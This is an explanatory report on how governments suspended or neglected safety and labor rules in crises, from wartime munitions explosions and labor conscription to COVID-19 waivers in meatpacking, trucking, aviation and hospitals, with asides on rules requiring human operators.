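The chemical company Brunner Mond had a plant at Silvertown in east London, among terraces of workers' houses. In 1915, the government ordered it to produce the explosive TNT there. The company resisted because so many people lived nearby, according to London Museum's *Silvertown 1917*, but eventually consented. Lord Moulton, who was in charge of explosives supply, knew of the danger. The Conversation reports that he later explained he could see no other way to get the purification works in time.

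On January 19, 1917, a fire started on the upper floors of the Silvertown plant, where workers melted TNT to purify it. A few minutes later, about 50 tons exploded. The Museum of London's *Silvertown Explosion 1917* reports 73 deaths and damage to between 60,000 and 70,000 properties. The official inquiry found no definite cause. According to The History of London's *The Silvertown Explosion*, it considered the most likely causes to be a spark from friction or impact and spontaneous ignition in or near the melting pot. It also judged the site totally unsuitable and the company negligent.

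TNT was exempt from the Explosives Act, so the government could put the plant there without suspending the law. City Monitor reports that after a TNT explosion at Ardeer, Scotland, in 1915, a committee recommended ending the exemption, but the government ignored the advice. The Act required explosives factories to get a license for their site, so applying it to TNT would have made officials consider the plant's distance from the houses. They might still have approved the plant because they wanted it urgently.

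The inquiry listed 29 earlier fires or accidental detonations of TNT. In April 1917, a minister refused to publish the report because it would give the enemy information about making explosives, though the government had released a summary of the conclusions (Hansard, 1917). The full report stayed secret until the 1950s.

### Halifax, 1917

Before the First World War, ships carrying explosives could not enter the inner harbor at Halifax, Nova Scotia. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Halifax Explosion*, the British Admiralty took command of the port in wartime and let these ships through to Bedford Basin, the sheltered anchorage where convoys assembled. The change also had a safety purpose, because nets protected the inner harbor from submarines. Armstrong (1998), in *Letters from Halifax*, notes that German submarines made no major incursion into the western Atlantic in 1917, but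 the navy could not have known that beforehand.

On December 6, 1917, the French ship *Mont-Blanc* was heading for the basin with almost 3,000 tons of explosives and benzol, a flammable fuel. It collided with the Norwegian steamer *Imo* in the narrow channel below the basin. Sparks set the benzol alight, and about 20 minutes later the cargo exploded. Scanlon, in *Source of Threat and Source of Assistance*, puts the toll at 1,963 dead and 9,000 injured, mostly civilians.

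Officials had also become lax about enforcing the harbor's traffic rules. Maybee's *The Persecution of Pilot Mackey* describes serious confusion over who controlled shipping. Pilots were supposed to report their movements to the navy's chief examining officer, Frederick Wyatt, but did not always do so. Wyatt testified that his superior had shown him government documents advising against punishing them. This was unannounced enforcement discretion. Wyatt apparently never learned that the *Imo* had failed to leave the day before. The next morning the ship came down the wrong side of the channel, probably too fast. The *Mont-Blanc*'s pilot had asked the navy for special orders to protect his ship and received none.

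The first inquiry blamed the *Mont-Blanc* alone, but in 1920 the Privy Council in London, the empire's highest court, held both ships at fault for not reversing sooner. Scanlon points out that the inquiry considered only who was responsible for the collision, not why the *Mont-Blanc* was passing through the inner harbor when it could have anchored near the entrance, or why other ships were moving at the same time. Better traffic control might have prevented the collision, and the prewar ban would have kept the cargo away from the city whatever the pilots did.

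### Bombay, 1944

Bombay allowed no explosives in its port area until 1940, when it relaxed the rule to support the war, according to MSIAC (2023), NATO's munitions safety center. On April 12, 1944, the British freighter *Fort Stikine* docked there with about 1,400 tons of ammunition and explosives. Twenty other ships lay in an area of roughly 500 by 800 meters. MSIAC estimates that the cargo contained more than a million kilograms of explosive. Under the NATO formula, that amount would have to be at least 2,200 meters from the nearest houses, but tenements stood next to the docks.

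At Karachi, the ship had filled its empty space with cotton, sulfur, resin and turpentine, "flouting all normal rules", as The National Archives puts it. Some of the cotton was stowed above and below explosives in the same hold. A commission of inquiry thought someone smoking in the hold had probably set the cotton alight with a cigarette or match, according to Papers Past's *Bombay Tragedy Was Largely Due To Neglect*.

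Smoke was visible at about 12:45 p.m. on April 14, but the crew did not raise the alarm for another hour. The fire brigade at first sent only two engines because the alarm it received did not mention explosives. The ship could not sail because its engines were under repair. The captain wanted to save his ship, the docks manager wanted tugs to tow it out of the harbor, and the fire chief wanted it to stay so his men could keep fighting the fire. None of them felt able to take overall command, even though the ship would have satisfied a rule that only required qualified people to be present.

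The cargo exploded at 4:06 p.m., and a second, larger explosion followed 27 minutes later. The commission counted 231 dead among dock employees, firefighters and other services, and at least 500 dead civilians. MSIAC estimates 1,000 to 1,500 deaths. The commission listed five causes. The first was the war itself, which had brought ships full of explosives into the docks, and the others included the cotton and the lack of central control at the fire.

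### Port Chicago, 1944

The US Navy built its ammunition port at Port Chicago, California, in a thinly settled area away from industry. On the night of July 17, 1944, the cargo ship *E. A. Bryan* exploded there during loading, with 1,780 tons of high explosives on board. MSIAC's *Port Chicago, California, USA* (2023) gives 320 deaths and 390 injuries. Everyone who died was on the ships or the pier, according to a Navy history of the station reproduced by ibiblio (1945). The explosion was comparable in scale to the one at Halifax, but the site's isolation spared the surrounding population.

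The Navy used enlisted men as loaders because it could not be sure of getting enough commercial stevedores. The Navy was segregated. All the men handling ammunition were Black, and their commissioned officers were white. MSIAC reports that the loaders had little training in handling explosives and that their officers had not been trained to supervise the work. The officers wrote each crew's hourly tonnage on a chalkboard and bet on the results.

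The Coast Guard issued wartime regulations for loading explosives in October 1943. According to the Navy court of inquiry's findings, transcribed in ibiblio's *PC Findings*, Port Chicago was instructed to follow them "in principle", but to follow the rules on stowing and separating explosives in detail. Crews rolled depth charges, hoisted them in nets, sometimes worked without protective mats, and wore shoes with exposed nails. The court found that crews either could not comply and still get the ships loaded, or were using the method thought safest, and it did not attribute the breaches to ignorance.

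The Coast Guard normally also posted its own men at the loading, with the power to stop unsafe work. A naval commander could decline them in writing, and the one responsible for Port Chicago had done so. A rule requiring human operators would be similarly weak if the company running the control room could waive it.

In *Finding of Facts, Opinion and Recommendations*, published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, the court said that nobody could determine the cause because the explosion had killed the closest witnesses and destroyed the evidence. It thought the most probable cause was an unusually sensitive munition, defective or damaged, that went off during handling. It ranked rough handling second and a failure of the loading gear third. The court concluded that the breaches of the Coast Guard rules had not increased the danger, and it cleared the officers. It also found that full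 compliance would have made loading unreasonably slow, and advised that a rule nobody can follow "should be changed rather than ignored".

The Navy was judging itself, and the court's description of the Black loaders as unreliable and emotional suggests prejudice. The Naval History and Heritage Command's later *Port Chicago Naval Magazine Explosion* is more critical and concludes that growing demands led the command to override basic safety procedures. But the court's figures do not suggest that the crews were unusually fast or overworked. They averaged 8.2 tons per hatch per hour, compared with 8.7 for commercial stevedores at the nearby Mare Island depot and a target of 10. They worked seven hours a day on six days out of eight, so fatigue from long hours is an unlikely explanation. The contests could still have encouraged inexperienced men to handle munitions roughly.

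### Suspension, neglect and accident

The four disasters give different answers about what keeping the rule would have achieved.

| Disaster | Deaths | What happened to the rule | Would keeping it have prevented the explosion? | Would it have saved lives if the cargo or plant had exploded anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silvertown | 73 | The government never applied its explosives law to TNT | Unclear | Probably, if officials had refused a license for the site |
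| Halifax | 1,963 | The Admiralty lifted a ban, and officials tolerated breaches of traffic rules | Very probably | Yes, because the ban kept explosives away from the city |
| Bombay | About 730 to 1,500 | The port relaxed a ban, and the ship broke the rules on mixed cargo | Probably | Yes, because the ban kept explosives out of the docks |
| Port Chicago | 320 | The command followed loading rules selectively | Unknown | Probably not, because these rules governed handling |

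The evidence that a formal suspension contributed to disaster is strongest for Halifax and Bombay. In both ports, lifting the ban brought explosives close to large numbers of people, and informal neglect then made an explosion more likely. At Port Chicago, the neglect is well documented but its link to the explosion is not, and a defective munition could have gone off even if handled carefully. Silvertown involved a failure to extend a rule rather than a suspension.

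### Explosions and tonnage

Factories and ports handled far more explosives in wartime, so accidents would be expected to increase even if the risk per ton stayed the same. An increase alone therefore would not prove that relaxing the rules had made the work more dangerous. If a country normally had one serious explosion a year and its tonnage rose tenfold, it should expect about ten a year, but chance could easily produce any number from four to 17. Only a count above that range would be good evidence that the risk per ton had risen.

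These disasters cannot show whether that happened. Armstrong reports that close to 2,000 commercial ships passed through Halifax in 1917, but the risk per voyage depends on how many of them carried explosives. Similarly, calculating an accident rate from the 29 earlier TNT incidents in the Silvertown report would require knowing how much TNT factories had processed. Wartime secrecy may also have hidden smaller accidents. Death tolls are a poor substitute for accident counts because larger loads can make each explosion deadlier even if explosions per ton do not increase.

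Minor incidents may not give much warning of a major explosion. At Port Chicago, the amount of ammunition damaged in handling and sent back for repair fell considerably in the months before the explosion.

### What changed afterward

After Silvertown, the British government restricted TNT production to less residential districts. In Halifax, newspapers and local politicians demanded tighter rules on explosives. On February 1, 1918, Canada's minister of marine told the mayor that barring munitions ships from every pier would "retard very seriously the prosecution of the war", and hinted that a ban could also hurt the port's future. The explosion had delayed convoys by only a few days, so the military case for using the harbor was almost as strong as before.

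The authorities later tightened Halifax's harbor regulations, but munitions ships returned in the Second World War. In July 1945, an ammunition barge blew up at the naval magazine on Bedford Basin and set off a series of explosions that lasted into the next day. Nova Scotia Archives' *Explosion of Munitions at Magazine near Dartmouth* reports one death and the smooth evacuation of much of the city's North End. People had time to leave because the stores did not all explode at once.

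The Navy carried out most of the Port Chicago court's recommendations before the war ended. Investigations of the explosion contributed to later rules on quantities and distances, according to MSIAC. The Contra Costa County Bar Association's *History of the Port Chicago Disaster* mentions advice never to make loading a competition. The Navy also assigned some white sailors to load ammunition in rotation with Black crews, though it kept the crews segregated at first.

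Three weeks after the explosion, officers ordered 328 of the surviving loaders back to work, and 258 refused, saying they feared another explosion. Civilian stevedores could have quit, but the Navy tried 50 of the 258 for mutiny. A court-martial convicted all 50 and sentenced them to eight to 15 years in prison. Lesser courts-martial convicted the other 208. The Navy released 47 of the 50 in January 1946, but their convictions remained.

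In July 2024, the Secretary of the Navy, Carlos Del Toro, exonerated the 256 men whose convictions still stood. The Navy's lawyers had found that the courts tried the men together despite their conflicting interests and denied them a meaningful right to counsel. The trials also took place before the court of inquiry's report on the explosion was available for their defense.

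## Compulsory work and essential-worker designations

The loaders at Port Chicago were sailors under military law, but governments have also forced civilians to stay in their jobs, usually when workers were scarce. These cases look encouraging for a rule requiring human operators, because governments worked hard to keep people there.

Labor direction is the legal power to assign people to jobs or forbid them to leave. The table compares these two forms with two similar measures.

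| Measure | What the worker must do | May the worker quit? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military conscription | Serve in the armed forces, under military law | No | Britain's National Service Acts |
| Labor direction by assignment | Take a particular civilian job | Only with permission | Britain's coal ballot, 1943 |
| Labor direction by a ban on leaving | Stay in the present job | Only with permission | Britain's Essential Work Order, 1941 |
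| Essential-worker designation | Nothing | Yes | The US federal list, 2020 |

An essential-worker designation usually lifts a restriction, such as a stay-at-home order. It can also exempt a worker from conscription, in which case a worker who quits may be drafted.

### Britain's Essential Work Order

On May 22, 1940, as German armies overran northern France, the British Parliament gave the government control over everyone's labor and property in about three hours. Parker (1957), in *Manpower*, the official history of Britain's wartime labor policy, records that a regulation made the same day let the Minister of Labour, Ernest Bevin, direct anyone to do any work they were capable of. Bevin preferred persuasion and had first proposed a scheme without compulsion. By mid-1945 his officials had issued about 1.09 million directions, though some 762,000 of these sent men to building and civil engineering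 work. Parker thinks the power worked mainly as a threat, because people who knew officials could compel them usually accepted the job on offer.

The Essential Work Order of March 1941 affected far more people, covering about 8.6 million workers at 63,400 workplaces by the end of 1943. Before putting a workplace on the register, the ministry was supposed to check its pay, its welfare arrangements and, where necessary, its training. After registration, the employer needed permission from a ministry official, the National Service officer, to dismiss anyone except for serious misconduct, and workers needed the same official's permission to leave. Either side could appeal to a local board made up of an employer, a worker and a chairman whom the minister appointed.

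In exchange, employers had to pay a guaranteed wage even when they had no work to offer, as long as the worker was available and willing to do other reasonable tasks. The leaving certificates of the First World War had carried no such guarantee. Oliver Lyttelton, President of the Board of Trade, defended the policy in Hansard, arguing that nobody could ask miners to stand idle without pay while the Order stopped them working elsewhere.

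The ministry adjusted the arrangement as disputes arose. From March 1942, a worker who won an appeal against dismissal could get the job back with pay for the time lost. That year the ministry also sped up prosecutions for absence or persistent lateness, according to the Ministry of Labour Gazette. An MP complained in Hansard (1942) that the Order had become one-sided in government-owned factories, which could stop workers from leaving but did not have to take back those they had wrongly dismissed.

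Judging by Parker's figures on permissions, the Order appears to have restrained workers more than employers. Between 1941 and the end of 1945, officials granted 79 percent of the 6.9 million applications from people who wanted to leave their jobs and 97 percent of the 3.2 million applications from employers who wanted to discharge workers. The rule therefore seldom stopped employers who applied, though they may have applied only when they had a good case, and the ministry often wanted surplus workers released for more urgent jobs.

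Some workers gained lasting security. Dockers had traditionally gathered twice a day hoping an employer would pick them, and earned nothing if none did. Under a special version of the Essential Work Order, dockers who attended 11 of these calls a week received pay whether or not they found work. In return, they had to accept any suitable job, if necessary at another port. The arrangement became the model for a postwar scheme. Parker calls the Order perhaps the least resented form of compulsion that Britain imposed on civilians during the war.

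### Conscripts in the coal mines

The British government let coal miners go too soon. Many became unemployed in mid-1940, when Britain lost its export markets in France and Italy. An order meant to keep miners in the industry was already in force, but the government allowed those who were unemployed to take other jobs. By the spring of 1941, more than 70,000 miners were in the armed forces or in other industries that now had Essential Work Orders of their own.

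The 1942 issue of the Ministry of Labour Gazette that included *Employment, Wages, Cost of Living, and Trade Disputes in February* also summarized a parliamentary committee's report on the mines, which concluded that the Essential Work Order for coal had come too late when it took effect in May 1941. Bevin appealed for 50,000 former miners to return voluntarily, but hardly any did. He then required everyone who had left the industry since 1935 to register, but by December the mines had gained only about 17,000 workers.

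In 1943, the government wanted to add 20,000 people to a mining workforce of about 700,000. After a publicity campaign failed, Bevin introduced a lottery among fit young men due to be called up. At each draw, officials picked one or more digits, and men whose registration numbers ended in one of them went to the mines instead of the army. Only men accepted for flying duties or as submarine artificers, and men in a few highly skilled trades, were exempt.

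About 40 percent of the men chosen appealed, mostly because they preferred the armed forces or believed they were medically unfit. The appeal boards rejected nearly 95 percent of the cases they heard. By the end of October 1944, the government had prosecuted 500 of the 16,000 men chosen by then, and 143 had gone to prison. Many of the men who refused had wanted to join the army all along, and a man who still refused after serving three months could expect to do so if he was fit.

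The ballot sent 21,800 men to the mines. Volunteers brought the number of "Bevin Boys", as the public called them, to nearly 48,000, and the last conscripts did not leave until 1948. The Bevin Boys eased the shortage, but few wanted to stay in mining, and Britain's coal output still fell in 1944 and 1945. The conscripts were beginners who could not readily replace the experienced men the industry had lost.

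Compulsion was also hard to enforce against workers who acted together. In January 1942, miners at Betteshanger colliery in Kent struck illegally over pay for a difficult coal face. The government prosecuted all 1,050 underground workers. A court imprisoned three union officials and fined the rest, but by May only nine had paid. Magistrates were reluctant to order arrests because there were too few police and prison places, and arrests would probably have caused another strike. The Ministry of Labour advised them not to use the warrants, and by then the miners had won most of what they wanted.

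Young workers not yet eligible for the ballot also resisted it. In March 1944, nearly 12,000 apprentices in shipbuilding and engineering struck to demand exemption. Bevin ordered medical examinations for strikers of military age, and those found fit were to be sent into the army. The strike collapsed within about two weeks.

Some controls on civilian workers outlasted the war. In September 1947, a Labour government facing economic trouble again restricted miners' freedom to leave their industry and required most job seekers to use official labor exchanges.

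### The War Manpower Commission

President Roosevelt created the War Manpower Commission in April 1942 to coordinate the American labor supply, but it had much less power than Bevin's ministry. *Mobilizing Labor*, a chapter of an American official history, attributes this partly to the country's large reserves of labor. When the United States entered the war, about four million people were still unemployed and many women were available for work. Employers could usually find workers, and neither they nor the unions wanted the government to take over hiring.

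The commission's main tool was the certificate of availability. Under local agreements, employers at war plants promised not to hire anyone from another essential plant without a certificate from the previous employer or the public employment service. Their compliance was voluntary. A worker who could not get a certificate from an employer could apply to the employment service or misbehave to get fired.

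According to *Allocating Labor Supply*, a later chapter of the same history, officials denied 2.3 percent of requests in the San Francisco area in November 1943, 4.6 percent in San Diego and 8.3 percent in Los Angeles. British officials denied about 23 percent of applications to leave that year. The American agreements probably did little to reduce turnover. By June 1943, Boeing's Seattle plant had employed 250,000 people since June 1940 but had only 39,000 on staff.

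Draft boards had more power over men of military age. Under a rule of December 1944, a man deferred because of his job could lose his deferment if he quit without his board's consent. By the following June, the army had inducted about 45,000 men under the rule, including some who did not meet its physical standards. It usually put them in camps briefly and then offered to send them back to their old jobs as reservists, which few declined.

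Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law in January 1944 and again a year later, with the support of the War and Navy departments. Employers and unions opposed it. In February 1945, the House of Representatives passed a bill to keep draft-age men in essential jobs or assign them to one. The Senate preferred to penalize employers who broke hiring rules, but not workers, and the war in Europe ended before the two chambers agreed.

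The commission tried to show that it could move workers without a new law by cutting the number of people less essential plants could employ. The effort failed completely in New Bedford, Massachusetts, which became a test case. *Allocating Labor Supply* concludes that labor shortages never slowed American production enough to force Congress to act, but that the weak controls might have become a serious problem in a longer or costlier war. The US National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* dates the commission's abolition to September 19, 1945, within weeks of Japan's surrender.

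### Essential workers in 2020

On March 19, 2020, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, published a list of essential critical infrastructure workers. It included nurses, grocery staff, power plant operators and meat processing workers. State governors were closing businesses to slow the spread of COVID-19, and the agency offered the list as advice on which workers to exempt.

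The document described itself as advisory and had no legal force, but many governors used it in their own orders, which allowed people to go to work. Other governors wrote different lists. None of this required essential workers to report to work, but those who refused could lose their jobs, and some states warned that anyone who turned down an offer to return would also lose unemployment benefits.

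Britain's wartime Order and the American federal list used similar words but placed very different obligations on employers. A factory that the British ministry classed as essential had to guarantee wages and meet welfare standards, while the American list allowed employers to stay open without requiring them to give their workers anything extra.

The label did affect safety advice. On April 8, 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised that critical workers exposed to the virus could keep working if they had no symptoms and took precautions such as wearing masks. The usual advice at the time was a 14-day quarantine.

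### The meatpacking order

Meat plants had some of the worst early COVID-19 outbreaks, because people worked close together indoors for long shifts. In April 2020, several large plants closed, some under pressure from state or local officials. On April 28, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13917* (2020), which warned that closing one large beef plant could deprive the country of more than 10 million servings a day.

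The order found that meat and poultry met the Defense Production Act's test for controlling scarce goods and gave the president's powers over them to the Secretary of Agriculture. It directed him to "take all appropriate action" to ensure that plants kept operating in line with federal safety guidance. The order did not itself require any plant to stay open, though many people thought it did. Fawell and Eyink (2020), two lawyers writing the next day in *President Trump Issues Executive Order Invoking Defense Production Act*, noted that the government could now direct production and supply "should it wish to do so". The Department of Agriculture never issued a binding order to a plant under these powers.

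Neither the Act nor the order gave the government power to make anyone work, so a plant could lawfully open and still lack the staff to run.

The CDC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, had issued the guidance two days earlier. It recommended keeping workers six feet apart where feasible, putting barriers between them, staggering shifts, screening for symptoms and providing face coverings. These were compensating controls only in a loose sense, because they were voluntary and "where feasible" gave companies much discretion over distancing. On the day of the order, OSHA said it would use its enforcement discretion to take into account good-faith efforts to follow the guidance, and would generally not cite companies that made them.

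*Updated executive order to meat industry no more closures* (Food Safety News, 2020) quotes Agriculture Secretary Sonny Perdue calling workers' health and safety "paramount." In 2022, a congressional subcommittee reported that Trump's executive order to the meat industry had much in common with a proposed order drafted by Tyson Foods' lawyers. An industry association had sent that draft to the Department of Agriculture about a week before Trump signed the order.

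By April 27, the day before the order, the CDC had counted 4,913 infections and 20 deaths among workers at 115 plants in 19 states. By May 31, it had counted 16,233 infections and 86 deaths at 239 plants in 23 states. The increase does not measure the order's effect, because testing had expanded, more states were reporting, and many of the infected workers had caught the virus before April 28. The congressional subcommittee found in 2021 that five of the largest companies had recorded at least 59,000 infections and 269 deaths among their workers by February of that year. Some of those workers were presumably infected outside work.

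Meat production recovered quickly, and by early June the Department of Agriculture said that plants were running at 95 percent or more of the previous year's level. The order may have helped by discouraging local officials from closing plants. But companies had also added barriers and tests, and sick workers had recovered, so no one can say how much the order contributed.

Press reports suggested that the order would protect companies from sick workers' claims through the liability clause in section 707 of the Defense Production Act. The National Provisioner, a trade magazine, observed that the clause is broadly worded and that very few cases had considered whether an order under the Act could override a state shutdown. But the government had not ordered any particular plant to run, so companies had little basis for claiming that they were obeying an order.

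Families of workers who had died sued Tyson over its plants in Iowa and Texas. Tyson argued that the cases belonged in federal court because it had been carrying out federal instructions. Two federal appeals courts disagreed, in 2021 and 2022, because the government had encouraged the company to keep operating but had not directed it to. The cases went back to state courts, where workers' compensation laws usually bar employees from suing their employer for ordinary negligence. OSHA's penalties were small. In September 2020, it proposed a fine of $13,494 for Smithfield over its plant in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, where nearly 1,300 workers had been infected and four had died. It proposed $15,615 for JBS over a plant in Colorado where six had died.

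### Ukraine's wartime labor law

Less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, Ukraine's parliament passed a law on employment under martial law. It raised the maximum normal working week from 40 hours to 60, cut the minimum weekly rest from 42 hours to 24, and let employers refuse leave to staff at critical infrastructure. An amendment that July confined the 60-hour week to people working at critical infrastructure. Sixty hours is close to the point beyond which British munitions workers produced little more.

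The law also let employers dismiss people who were on sick leave or vacation, and move workers to different jobs without their consent to deal with the effects of fighting. Women could work underground if they agreed. Workers whose workplace was in a combat area could quit without the usual notice, unless they worked at critical infrastructure. The law lapses when martial law ends. Soldiers, rather than any such law, kept staff at work at reactors under Russian occupation.

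Ukraine also exempts some critical workers from mobilization. Under the rules in force in 2025, an employer the government classed as critical could generally reserve up to half of its staff liable for military service. Some employers, such as arms manufacturers, could reserve more. To qualify, a company commonly had to pay an average wage of at least 20,000 hryvnias a month, then a little under $500.

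A reserved worker may legally resign but then loses the exemption. For a man of military age, this can be a stronger reason to stay than a ban on quitting, much as it was for Americans under the 1944 draft rule. The limit of one-half also leaves the employer to choose which operators it most needs to keep.

### Need for operators and preference for them

Several of these measures protected workers only for as long as nobody could replace them, so they don't show that governments value human operators and would protect them in a crisis. In 1942, Congress told draft boards to defer essential farm workers "until such time as a satisfactory replacement can be obtained". From 1944, most American men under 26 in industry could stay out of the army only if officials certified that they were irreplaceable. When British officials moved young women out of shops and into war work, they let those in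 pivotal positions stay until a reasonable substitute was available.

These decisions rarely involved machines, but one did in 1944, after Vickers-Armstrong put a semi-skilled worker in charge of a new American machine for cutting steel plate at its Tyneside shipyard. The boilermakers' union said that its skilled members should run the machine, and in October they stopped working on the usual terms. The Admiralty, which urgently needed the ships, asked the firm in late November to stop using the machine while a court of inquiry considered the dispute. The firm agreed, but the boilermakers still refused to work normally until January, after a court had fined 136 of them.

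The government let a machine sit idle during the war because it needed the same men to build the rest of the ship. Operators would not have that leverage if a machine could do their whole job. They would depend on a rule that stopped their employer from removing them, and British officials waived such a rule in 97 percent of the cases they considered.

Companies can also respond to a shortage of workers by automating. In December 2021, Tyson announced that it would spend more than $1.3 billion on automation over three years. A government at war has a further reason to welcome automation, because it may free workers for the army. If software could run a Ukrainian control room, the shortage of people that had kept its operators out of the army would become a reason to draft them.

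## COVID-19 waivers in trucking, aviation and hospitals

In early 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic caused different shortages in three American industries that rely on licensed workers. Trucking companies had urgent loads that drivers could not always deliver within their legal hours. Airlines had more pilots than they could use, but the pilots could not easily get the medical exams and simulator sessions that kept them qualified. Hospitals ran short of nurses. Regulators suspended rules in all three industries, but only the hospital waivers reduced the number of qualified people who had to be present.

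| Rule lifted | Who lifted it | Main period | Effect on required numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers' hours | Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | March 2020 to October 2022 | None |
| Pilots' training, medical exams and recent flying | Federal Aviation Administration | March 2020 to March 2021 | None |
| Medicare's conditions for hospitals | Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services | March 2020 to May 2023 | Some care no longer needed a doctor or nurse on site |
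| Nurse-to-patient ratios | California Department of Public Health | December 2020 to February 2021 | Fewer nurses for the same patients |

### Truck drivers' hours

A truck driver may normally drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour working window, and must then take 10 hours off. On March 13, 2020, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, lifted these limits for drivers carrying relief supplies. FMCSA's *Emergency Declaration Under 49 CFR § 390.23 No. 2020-002* (2020) covered medical supplies, disinfectant, food for restocking stores, and people and equipment needed for quarantine, but not routine deliveries. It was the first nationwide relief FMCSA had issued, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

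Besides suspending the hours limits, the declaration exempted drivers carrying relief from federal rules on vehicle inspections and on driving while ill or tired, although they still needed a commercial license, insurance and drug tests. It set no new maximum on driving time. The main safeguard was that drivers had to get 10 hours off if they said they needed immediate rest, and whenever they returned to base. By August, FMCSA's *Extension of the Modified Expanded Emergency Declaration 2020-002* (2020) also banned fatigued driving and required carriers to report crashes within 24 hours.

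The first declaration was due to expire after 30 days, but the agency kept extending it for 31 months. For the first 17 months, it did not ask carriers whether they were using the relief. It began requiring monthly reports in September 2021 and, having no better figure, planned for almost 204,000 a month. It received an average of 477 a month over the first six months, according to FMCSA's *Acknowledgement of Use of COVID-19 Emergency Declaration Relief*. Some carriers may have used the waiver without reporting it, but *FMCSA Extends COVID-19 Emergency Declaration for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2020) noted that even in May 2020 many eligible fleets were choosing not to use it.

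There is little evidence on crashes under the waiver. In August 2022, FMCSA knew of only two, both involving propane delivery trucks and neither causing serious injury. One driver admitted to falling asleep, and the other said he was tired when he backed into a building, according to Land Line's *FMCSA reports two crashes under emergency declaration since March 2020*. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which publishes Land Line, argued that the low count showed drivers could be trusted with more flexible hours.

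Two crashes is an implausibly low count. American police record roughly 1.5 crashes for every million miles that large trucks travel. If each of the 477 monthly reports represented ten trips of 200 miles, the trucks covered about 950,000 miles a month. At that rate, they would have had about 40 crashes by August 2022. The real mileage is unknown, but missing reports are a more likely explanation for the low count than exceptionally safe driving.

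For *Measuring the Impacts of COVID-19 on the Trucking Industry*, Hernandez and Velasquez (2021) surveyed 520 drivers about their work before and during the pandemic. The number who said they drove tired "very often" fell by about 38 percent, and drivers reported fewer lapses of concentration and longer stretches between breaks. The survey did not isolate drivers who used the waiver, and emptier roads may have made everyone's work less tiring. FMCSA later conceded that its pandemic data were too limited to show how the exemption affected safety.

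### Pilots' qualifications

In mid-April 2020, about 95 percent fewer people passed through American airport security than a year earlier. Pilots without flights risked losing their qualifications, because an airline pilot must train regularly and make three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, in an aircraft or an approved simulator. An airline captain's medical certificate lasts a year, or six months for captains aged 40 or older.

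In late March, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that, until the end of June, it would not take action against pilots for flying on medical certificates that had expired during the emergency. It did not want routine exams to take up doctors' time or expose pilots to infection. About a month later, it issued a temporary regulation that extended medical certificates and some training and testing deadlines, mostly by a few months. Airlines received separate exemptions. The regulation set conditions on who could use the relief and required some operators to plan how they would manage the added risk. The FAA amended the regulation twice before it expired on March 31, 2021. European authorities granted similar extensions under an exemption clause in EU aviation law.

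No major aviation authority appears to have reduced the required number of pilots or cabin crew as a pandemic measure. American airlines still needed at least two pilots on every flight. The minimum number of flight attendants depends on the number of seats, not passengers, so a nearly empty jet with 150 seats still needed three. When airlines carried freight in empty passenger cabins, regulators generally required people on board who could detect and fight a fire there.

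This is weak evidence that minimum-crew rules can stay in force during a crisis, because airlines had no shortage of crew. Congress was paying them to keep workers they did not need. A March 2020 relief law offered passenger airlines $25 billion for wages if they laid nobody off before October.

Pilots fell out of practice even though airlines had enough of them. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, reported that in the spring of 2020 the rate of unstable approaches, in which an aircraft comes in too fast, too high or badly aligned, rose to more than twice its usual level. That September, a Lion Air jet carrying more than 300 people briefly ran off the runway at Medan, Indonesia. Investigators reported that the captain had flown for less than three hours in the previous 90 days and that the first officer had not flown since February 1. This doesn't prove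 that a waiver caused the incident, since pilots can keep some qualifications current in a simulator. But the cockpit had its full crew, and a control room could likewise meet a rule requiring human operators even if those operators had lost their skills.

### Medicare's conditions for hospitals

Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people 65 and over, pays only hospitals that meet its conditions. Few hospitals can do without that money, so the conditions work much like regulations. Section 1135 of the Social Security Act lets the health secretary waive them when the president has declared an emergency or disaster and the secretary has declared a public health emergency. In March 2020, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began issuing blanket waivers that hospitals could use without applying.

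Some of these waivers relaxed the rules on who could do a job. Nurse anesthetists could work without a doctor's supervision where state law allowed it, and nursing homes could employ aides for more than four months even if they had not completed the usual training and certification.

Other waivers let doctors supervise care remotely. Small rural hospitals no longer had to have a doctor come in to supervise care, as long as one was available by phone, radio or other electronic means. For some outpatient services, a supervising doctor could watch by live video instead of being in the building.

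The largest change of this kind came in November 2020, when CMS let approved hospitals treat some patients at home. It waived the requirement that hospitals provide on-site nursing around the clock, with a registered nurse immediately available to every patient. Each home patient instead had to receive at least two in-person visits a day from nurses or specially trained paramedics, and the hospital had to be able to get emergency help to the home within 30 minutes. A 2024 CMS study found generally lower death rates among these patients than among similar patients in hospital wards. However, hospitals had chosen patients they thought suitable for home care, so the comparison probably makes the program look better than it was.

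### California's nurse ratios

California has required minimum nurse-to-patient ratios throughout its hospitals since 2004. In December 2020, as a winter wave of infections filled intensive care units, the state health department offered hospitals fast-track waivers that allowed each nurse to care for more patients.

| Unit | Normal maximum patients per nurse | Maximum under the waiver |
|---|---|---|
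| Intensive care | 2 | 3 |
| Step-down (between intensive care and a ward) | 3 | 4 |
| Emergency department | 4 | 6 |
| Telemetry (continuous heart monitoring) | 4 | 6 |
| Medical and surgical wards | 5 | 7 |

An intensive care unit with 12 patients normally needed six nurses on duty, but only four with a waiver. Nurses' unions protested that hospitals had had months to hire and train more staff. Hospital managers replied that they could not find enough nurses anywhere, because the same wave was hitting much of the country. The department stopped the fast-track waivers in early February 2021, when infections were falling.

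A shortage of workers caused this reduction in minimum staffing. No machines replaced the missing nurses, so the remaining nurses had less time for each patient. Without the reduction, hospitals might have had to turn patients away.

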